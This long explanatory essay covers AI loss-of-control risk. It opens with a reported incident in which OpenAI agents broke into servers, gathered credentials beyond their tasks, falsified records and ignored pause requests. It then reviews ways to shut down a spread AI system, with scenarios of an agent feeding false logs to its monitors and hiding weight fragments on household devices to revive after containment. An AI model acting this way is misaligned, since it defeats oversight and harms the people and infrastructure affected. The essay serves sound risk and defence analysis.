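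Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, and expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this within about six months. She argues that they might then gain control of later models and eventually of the company. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because the agents in this case were hardly trying to hide from people and later ones might.

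The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks much of the alarm is misplaced. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he argues that an agent that carries out thousands of a language model's suggestions in a row will naturally end up far from its original goal, much as a message gets garbled in a game of telephone. He also warns against assuming that the agents' reasoning reveals their intentions. Studies have found that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached an answer, and that they draw on science-fiction stories about AI when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems.

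Newport first explained the swarm as a standard way of splitting a big job among subordinate agents. Several readers objected that these agents had started on separate tasks and found one another, and on 1 September he added a correction saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. He also noted that OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation. OpenAI itself thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of training for authorised teamwork. That helps explain the collaboration but hardly makes it safer, because companies will go on training agents to work together.

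Newport's warning about the written reasoning is fair, particularly for the dramatic quotations that spread online. But the case for taking the incident seriously doesn't depend on those quotations. Hugging Face's records show what the agents did to its servers, whatever they wrote. The supposed motive also explains why agents that already had the answers kept working for days. As one of his readers argued, saying that the agents believed in a strict scorer is useful if it predicts that they would have behaved differently without that belief. And hundreds of agents pursued the project competently, so calling it a garbled goal describes it poorly, even if the project was pointless.

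The evidence supports Cotra's claim better on scale, cooperation and deception than on how close the agents were to trying to take control. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might help the group. This supports the idea that pursuing ordinary goals can give agents a reason to seek power or tamper with oversight. But there is no sign that they wanted to keep running, protect their goals from retraining or weaken OpenAI's ability to stop them. They were not united either, since they got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and took orders from strangers. The difference between an agent that cheats on a test and one that plans to take over a company may be a small change in training or a very large one, and no existing measurement can determine which. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) herself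 calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control.

The setting was also unusual. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the same models would behave much better in ordinary use. It is less reassuring about research inside AI companies, where developers run their newest models first and, in this case, ran them with fewer protections than customers get.

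Newport and Cotra agree more about the danger of such experiments than their tone suggests. Newport wants companies to stop running these agents altogether and to be strictly liable for any damage. One reader replied that agents working alone for long periods can do things that other AI systems cannot, and that requiring a person to approve every step would be impractical. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run, but it was already resuming some other research under the new controls.

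## Could people shut down an AI system that had spread?

OpenAI could end the July incident because it controlled the computers the agents were running on. If copies of the model had been running elsewhere, OpenAI would have needed help from many other people. Each copy can run on its own wherever there is suitable hardware, so switching off one machine leaves the copies on other machines running and able to make more. People would have to find every copy, which is hard once there are thousands.

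Another approach is to take away something that every copy needs. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, robots, production and electric power. An AI system needs all five to function at global scale, but some of them may be enough to keep it running in one region. Losing power stops a computer at once, whereas a system that can't get new chips could keep running until its old ones fail. A system with willing human helpers could do without robots, at least for a time. The list is ordered roughly by how much harm each shutdown would do to people, from least to most.

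### Cutting the power to one building

It should be easiest to cut off an AI system when people know where it is running. Even so, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US officials have no lawful way to do this quickly. They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, all of which could fail:

| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
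| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the agent and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines that the developer does not control |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot respond |
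| Force network companies to disconnect the building | Network providers, building operator | Officials miss one connection |
| Cut the building off from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent has computers abroad |

In one example, a mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. The original developer can't step in, because the licence gives it no control over the modified agent or the machines running it.

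If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through a court order, which takes time. Cutting a data centre off from the grid might then achieve little at first. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

The six chances to stop an AI system are not independent, because one action by the system can defeat more than one of them. For example, an agent that falsifies its logs avoids detection and also deprives officials of the evidence they would need in court. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could also deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

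*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that control over electricity gives people the most leverage over large, visible and concentrated sites. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy could run at many smaller sites that are harder to spot than the one where it was trained. If an AI system can move to new computers faster than officials can find it and order a shutoff, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

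### Three options with worldwide reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had already spread around the world. The paper assumes that the system is an imminent threat to humanity or the US government and might survive without human maintainers. It leaves out local measures such as isolating one data centre.

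The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. Nobody can find out how much equipment would survive without setting off a real pulse.

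Its reach is also limited. A bigger bomb hardly raises the field's peak strength, and the field exceeds three-quarters of that peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150, with pauses in between for the atmosphere to recover.

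Power grids might suffer more damage than computers in well-shielded buildings. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while shielded robots or stored backups might survive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable and notes that where officials know the AI's location, they could do less harm by cutting power to that area.

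Shutting down the internet would be less destructive. It would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but would not remove them. There are three main ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** The internet consists of many networks that tell one another which addresses they can reach. If nearly all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change.
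- **Names.** Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once other computers' stored records had expired. An AI system that already knew the numerical addresses would not need to look them up.
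- **Cables and exchanges.** Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points around the world, and undersea cables reportedly carry over 99% of internet traffic between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and companies' private links would still work.

The main uncertainty is whether the AI could find another route, and Vermeer suspects that a very capable system could. A partial shutdown might still slow it down a lot. The weights of a powerful model are a very large file, so losing the fastest connections would make copying difficult, although existing copies could still exchange short messages. The shutdown would do enormous harm to people because banks, traffic control, emergency services and parts of the power system rely on the internet. People would also have to organise the search for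 the remaining copies without the internet.

The last option is to send other software after the AI. Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist came up with "digital vermin", programs that would spread to as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead track down copies and delete them. Either could reach as far as the rogue system had, provided it was as good at breaking into computers. Both could damage machines that innocent people rely on, and both might be hard to remove afterwards. A built-in kill switch would make removal easier, but the rogue system might find and use it.

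It is unclear whether a hunter could be both effective and controllable. A rogue system with no restrictions might outmanoeuvre a restricted hunter, but removing the hunter's restrictions might turn it into a second rogue system. The hunter's biggest advantage would be hardware, since people could give it whole data centres while its target had to find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options.

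A small precedent is Welchia, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that someone released in August 2003. It deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the missing security update, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to help.

Vermeer concludes that if one country acts alone and in a hurry, the existing tools may not work against an AI system that has spread worldwide. Vermeer expects that governments and companies could do better if they agreed on local and national responses beforehand.

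### Which response fits which emergency?

Gruetzemacher's framework has three stages: containment, neutralisation and recovery. It recommends different kinds of containment depending on whether people lost control by accident or to an adversary.

In an accidental loss of control, no AI system is trying to escape. For example, many trading agents might react to one another so fast that they crash a market before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the systems ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading during a sharp fall or shut down a nuclear reactor. People can then investigate before resetting the circuit-breakers. A circuit-breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

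An adversary will look for a way around whatever people do. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends increasingly severe measures, each approved by more senior officials than the last. People would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

The framework sorts responses into three classes of severity:

- Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. They include closer monitoring and isolating the system.
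- Class 1 measures interfere with important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, splitting up networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and production on a huge scale. Leaders would accept a catastrophe in order to prevent something even worse.

OpenAI's response in July would be Class 0, or close to it. The incident is harder to classify as accidental or adversarial, because the agents broke into other people's computers and falsified records but showed no sign of trying to stay out of human control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responders need a way to tell the two apart and that the framework doesn't provide one.

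Gruetzemacher says leaders should be extremely confident before they order a Class 2 shutdown, but they may never become that confident in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worldwide power cut would kill 100 million people and would reliably prevent an AI takeover that would otherwise kill eight billion. The power cut would save lives on average if the chance of a takeover were above 1.25%. But leaders who acted whenever the chance was 2% would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and each mistake would kill 100 million people. Few people would give that order, so an AI system might be able to prevent a shutdown just by keeping the evidence ambiguous.

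With stored food, secure supplies of medicine and spare power equipment, a shutdown would kill fewer people, leaders would be more willing to order one, and recovery would be easier. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital networks for only a few days could cause severe shortages, and that a long search for hidden copies of the AI would add to the damage.

### Lifting containment too early

Responders would be under great pressure to restore power and networks, even if dormant copies of the AI might remain. Gruetzemacher gives an example of how an AI system might prepare for this. Before people contain it, the system splits its weights into pieces, hides them on many household devices, and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing the restrictions, the program reassembles the model and gives it a prompt the system wrote in advance.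 The revived system would probably run very slowly, but it would have information about how its previous attempt failed. People might have used up their emergency supplies by then, so containing the system a second time could be harder.

Restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode", so that people can check them before reconnecting them, would reduce this risk. People could also restore power but leave the networks off. Permanently disconnecting the old machines and replacing them would be the surest method, though Gruetzemacher doubts anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

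### What happened to worms and botnets?

Worms and botnets (networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely) are the best available evidence on how hard it is to remove self-spreading software. Some spread faster than anyone could respond. In January 2003, the number of machines infected with the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached roughly 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Network operators limited the damage by blocking its traffic. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but an unprotected machine could be infected again.

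Stopping a program that has spread can depend heavily on luck. The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm was trying to contact an unregistered web address, and registered it. Doing so turned out to activate a kill switch, which stopped most new infections from doing harm. But more than a year later, a variant of the worm shut down chip factories at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

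The Conficker worm shows that people can contain malicious software without neutralising it. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers, perhaps as many as 15 million. The worm checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions, so security companies and internet registries worked together to register or block those addresses before its creators could use them. When a new version began generating 50,000 possible addresses a day, they had to work with registries in more than 100 countries and territories. They largely prevented Conficker's creators from using the infected computers, but couldn't remove the worm from them. Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011.

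Police have sometimes managed to remove malicious software after it had spread to many computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than 1.6 million computers. They used those servers to send out an update that removed the software from victims' machines in April. By November, Emotet was back, because people who knew how to run it were still free and could use another botnet to spread it again.

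An advanced AI model's size would make it easier to suppress than a worm. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and could run on any vulnerable server, while the most capable models need expensive chips and a great deal of memory, so they can run in far fewer places. Copying one also means transferring a lot of data, which someone might notice. In most other respects, an AI system would be harder to suppress. Worms followed fixed instructions, and their authors took days or weeks to react to countermeasures. A capable AI system could react immediately, and any surviving copy could try to spread again, much as an Emotet operator who escaped arrest could try to rebuild the botnet.

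### Could hardening keep recovery possible?

Gruetzemacher proposes protecting some ways of shutting down an AI system before they are needed, so that the system cannot block all of them. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from people, with the check built into the hardware so that no software could bypass it. Power stations could have physical switches that no network command can override, and restarting a station could require two people on site. With these protections, a system that had taken over every network would still be dangerous, but people could stop it, though with terrible losses.

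This proposal builds on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of physics and computation. It could not, for example, try every possible value of a long random key, so it would have to use less certain methods, such as persuading the people who hold the key. Requiring several people to consent would make persuasion harder.

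As with AI guards that share a flaw, though, the extra people would add little protection if one forged order from a superior could fool them all. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a sympathetic but critical response, recalls Yudkowsky's experiments in which he played a confined superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. He often succeeded. The response also notes that Stuxnet, a cyberweapon, reached machines that had no internet connection. (It probably got in on a USB stick, so the case tells more against careless isolation than against isolation itself.)

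A bigger objection is the amount of work involved. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars would all need protection. Security experts would have to test and retest each safeguard, which could take years, and AI might advance too fast for them to keep up. An AI system might not have to defeat most of these protections if it could kill 1% of the world's population and frighten everyone else into submission. A far more capable system might also invent a weapon that nobody had thought to defend against.

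A misaligned system could offer to help design the protections, or wait until people removed them to save money, rather than attack them openly. Gruetzemacher hopes that strong defences would deter a system by making a takeover harder to plan, but he acknowledges that one expecting its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

Hardening is most promising against systems that can escape onto the internet but cannot easily invent new ways around physical barriers. Its great advantage is that it works no matter who built the system, including a reckless company or a hostile state. It may only give the system more to plan for if the system is as far beyond human ability as Yudkowsky has in mind.

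### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Even a good plan for shutting down an AI system is useless if leaders think they are dealing with something else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an exercise on this problem, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025 with different participants each time. Each two-hour session had between 11 and 14 participants, including current and former US officials and policy researchers. They played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

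In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents had made no demands, and nobody knew their goals.

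In the first turn, the best response depended on who was attacking. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent an attack on Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess might have ruled out the right response.

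The participants found measures that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut down only those. In the second turn, they considered options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

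The designers had decided how far the agents would spread, so that pessimism is not independent evidence that recovery would fail. The confusion over who was attacking is more informative. The scenario revealed the attacker's identity to participants after a week, whereas OpenAI needed nine days in July to recognise its own agents. An AI system could also try to delay identification by imitating a foreign government's hackers.

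### How prepared are governments?

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) found that governments lacked a common framework for analysing and responding to such emergencies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that two exercises at the Institute for Security and Technology also revealed a gap in people's understanding of the possible consequences. Since the July attack, politicians have paid more attention to the problem, but they have mostly focused on who should have the power to order a shutdown.

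In June 2026, the US government used a national-security order to force Anthropic to cut off access to some of its models. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, wrote that Washington had "switched off an AI model in three days". This is encouraging for cases where a cooperative company still controls its own servers, but it doesn't show that the government could stop copies running somewhere else.

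A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further by requiring leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and letting the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Such a switch could save time in an incident like July's, but would probably do little against a copy that had left the company's computers. In November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law. It warned that officials would also need to know what evidence should trigger a shutdown and whether anyone had tested the procedure.

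The British government has decided against an AI kill switch for now. Members of the House of Lords called for emergency shutdown powers (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026), but the government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). Its main argument was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting the BBC). That is true of a system that has spread, but Britain would still need a way to clear copies out of its own data centres. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime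 Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Laws on reporting incidents are further along. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models. Reports help governments learn from lapses, but 15 days is a long time if an AI system is copying itself, and companies can report only the lapses they notice.

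Shutting down an AI system that had spread across borders would require countries to cooperate or to violate one another's sovereignty. Participants in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, either government could use the channel to deny being behind an attack. The other would still have to decide whether to believe the denial, probably within hours and with little evidence.

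## How long will AI systems depend on people to keep running?

Besides an emergency shutdown, people may have a slower kind of leverage over an AI system, because AI systems can't yet maintain the machinery they run on. A system that got rid of the people who do that work would eventually stop running, and those people could also refuse to work for it.

### What would fail without people?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, argued that an AI system would probably doom itself if it killed everyone at once. It was responding to Yudkowsky's remark that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Power plants need staff and spare parts. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever created. Each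 step depends on a few companies, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads.

The system might be able to learn all these jobs, but it could not be confident of that without trying them. AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI system making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. If the system killed everyone before trying these jobs, it would risk its future on skills it had never tested.

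One reader objected that the post overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI system's side. For example, a system might run a tenth of its chips at a time and keep the rest as spares, which could make them last sixty years instead of six, though the power grid would probably fail long before then. The post's argument also assumes that the system has long-term goals and plans sensibly. AI Impacts grants that a system without such goals might destroy both humanity and itself, as some people commit murder-suicide.

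### Cotra's milestone and Lee's doubts

This protection would weaken greatly once AI became self-sufficient. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) counts AI as self-sufficient if the AI systems and their machinery, from chips to power stations, could keep making more copies indefinitely after every human suddenly died. A system able to maintain power stations through robots could still fail this test if people were doing the work by hand when they died, because it might not get the robots in place in time. Cotra doesn't expect this gap to last long, because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate, and that regulation and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years.

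Cotra later distinguished three levels of automation in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. At "adequacy", machines could barely keep an industry going by themselves. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Every major industry is still below adequacy. For example, a combine harvester still needs someone to operate it. A barely self-sufficient AI would be at adequacy in producing its own hardware and power. It could survive without people but would still be much better off with them, so it might choose to keep them for a while.

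Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. They debated this in the magazine Asterisk, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee).

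Lee's forecast comes partly from reporting on robots that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. Self-driving cars had a similar problem with software. Waymo's cars handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

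### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that companies are already making thousands of humanoid robots and that these robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is probably their "brains". In that case, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. Picking up an object without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which human hands judge using their many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record the data a robot would need to learn human touch. She also gave the usual reply, that other sensors might compensate, as radar and lidar do in self-driving cars.

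Some historical evidence supports Cotra. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with prostheses that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A skilled controller can evidently do a lot with poor hands, and factories could also redesign their tools to suit machines.

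Lee's other objection, which these examples don't address, is that robots are less durable than people. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee says that for most tasks a simpler machine can already do 90% of the work more cheaply, with a person bringing it the parts. He therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time.

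### Chip plants, mines and telephone poles

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra answered that companies could train AI systems on this knowledge while the experts are still around, because automating their work would be profitable. She added that more capable systems might also work it out for themselves from textbooks and experiments, though they would do the job badly at first. Lee wondered how profitable the automation would be, since chip plants have probably automated most of their routine tasks already and might not run much faster without people. But he agreed that building more plants would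 be very profitable. Cotra and Collier argued that AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make, and that a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to expand production in the United States.

Companies may have less to gain from automating work further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that a chip also depends on ores, transport and thousands of components, and there may be little money in training an AI system for each. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at about the same time from the same broad training, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in a similar way.

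Lee's most persuasive examples are jobs spread thinly around the world, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting fibre cables in crawl spaces. If robots can do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine but the mine still needs a person for the last 1%, that person has to be in Chile.

Binder argues that jobs that still need people would hardly slow an automated economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a reasonable claim about growth, but Lee's point about dependence still holds, because an economy 20 times as large would still stop if it needed people for one task in 20 and they all left.

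AI systems might also manage without robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and machines in laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee replies that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Replacing the human body might similarly require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also put nanotechnology last, after AI-directed human labour and fully automatic robot factories, although they allow that AI might develop it sooner. Cotra thinks it is hard to justify a very low probability for this route, and figures on robot production can't settle this part of the disagreement.

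### What would change their minds?

Lee and Cotra would both watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee would look at how many there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He said a rapid rise in their number would be a sign he was wrong, even if the robots were unimpressive, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for clumsy robot hands. Cotra would look at trends in the quality of robot hands and in production. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

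Cotra and Lee disagree about whether specialised machines are evidence for her view. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people, so only robots that can replace a whole worker would convince him that the remaining human work was disappearing. Cotra would most like someone to map the supply chain and count how many people AI systems still need. She guesses tens of millions.

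The number of humanoid robots is rising fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. The firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped so far in 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026).

Other counts vary a lot. For the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, while IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). These counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. The growth rates that TechNode and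 IDC report imply a doubling time of roughly five or six months.

By Lee's own test, this should count somewhat against him. But Denain and Rivière warn that the trend starts from a tiny base and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, data production and research accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Robots used for entertainment add to the total without replacing workers such as miners.

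The robots' performance in factories is mixed:

- UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said in January that its humanoids were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks (The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026)). Its target is 80% by 2027, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*.
- A prototype garment robot took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table at a trade fair in May. Its maker put its efficiency at 20 to 30% of a person's, as Yangcheng Evening News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) reports. An engineer in the same article said that robots still struggle to tighten screws, partly because some nuts are slightly off standard and an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand.
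- AgiBot's G2 worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without stopping, with a 99.9% success rate, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. If it did one operation every 20 seconds, that would still mean a failure about every five and a half hours.
- Agility's Digit carries 25-pound baskets of parts at a factory in South Carolina for eight hours a day, inside a plexiglass cage. IIoT World puts its cost at $10 to $25 an hour, compared with about $20 for an entry-level worker.

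The Robot Report adds that the best humanoids sort about 1,000 parcels an hour in demonstrations, while specialised machines sort between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Lee would expect this gap. Digit's hourly cost fits Cotra's view better, although the robot does only one simple job for that cost.

### How long would 100 million robots take?

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If manufacturers build 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, they will have built 10,000 × (2^n − 1) after n years. The total is about 10 million after ten years and passes 100 million early in the fourteenth year.

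The following table shows roughly how many years it would take to have 100 million robots in service, starting from the same 10,000 a year:

| Output doubles every | Robots never wear out | Robots last one year | Robots last one week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 year | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| 2 years | 24 | 28 | 39 |
| 3 years | 34 | 41 | 58 |

While output is doubling quickly, a short lifespan causes little delay, because most of the robots are new. The time required grows slowly with the number of robots needed. At annual doubling, five million robots would take about nine years and 100 million would take about 13.

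Lifespan matters much more once output stops growing. If production levelled off at 10 million robots a year, there would eventually be 100 million in service if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week. Keeping 100 million one-week robots in service would take more than five billion new ones a year. So Lee's worry about elbow motors is mostly about how large a robot workforce could ever get.

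Denain and Rivière found that the first parts to run out would be precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world's current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if robot makers got all of it. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run it. The first big wave of robots would therefore still depend on human labour.

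Their estimates leave out robots that help build more robots. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of robots might initially double in about a year if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. Binder reaches a similar figure for a whole automated economy, using official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another. Both calculations assume that AI can already do the physical work. Cotra and Lee disagree most about when that will happen, so Lee could accept a one-year doubling time and still expect the doubling to start decades from now.

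In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra predicted that AI systems would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thought they could then use human labour to build robots and control the whole process of making more of themselves, perhaps within a year or two. This timeline looks too short if they start with few robots, since Denain and Rivière find that building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. It is more plausible if companies have automated much of the supply chain by then, as Cotra expects.

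### Does needing people mean needing their consent?

Even if Lee is right that AI systems will need people for another 50 years, people would be safe only if they could use that dependence to restrain the systems. They might not be able to, because a system could need people's work and still act without their permission.

Most of the people who keep data centres running work for wages, and few know what the computers are being used for. A rogue AI system with money could go on paying them. If it worked through ordinary companies with human directors, a miner in Chile would have no reason to suspect that an AI system was behind the payments. It could also use force, as slaveholders in the American South did for generations to control the enslaved people whose labour they depended on.

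AI Impacts answers that the system would need cooperation from everyone it depended on, which is much harder than persuading a small group of its choosing. This reply is good if the system has to persuade people to support a takeover, but weak if the work looks normal. People who wanted to strike would then find it harder to coordinate than the system would. They would have to discover whom they were working for, agree to stop, and keep others from taking their places.

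Some workers would have much more leverage than others. A strike by grid operators would take effect far sooner than one by chip engineers, no matter how hard the engineers are to replace. Miners and technicians would lose much of their leverage if the system could teach newcomers to do their jobs.

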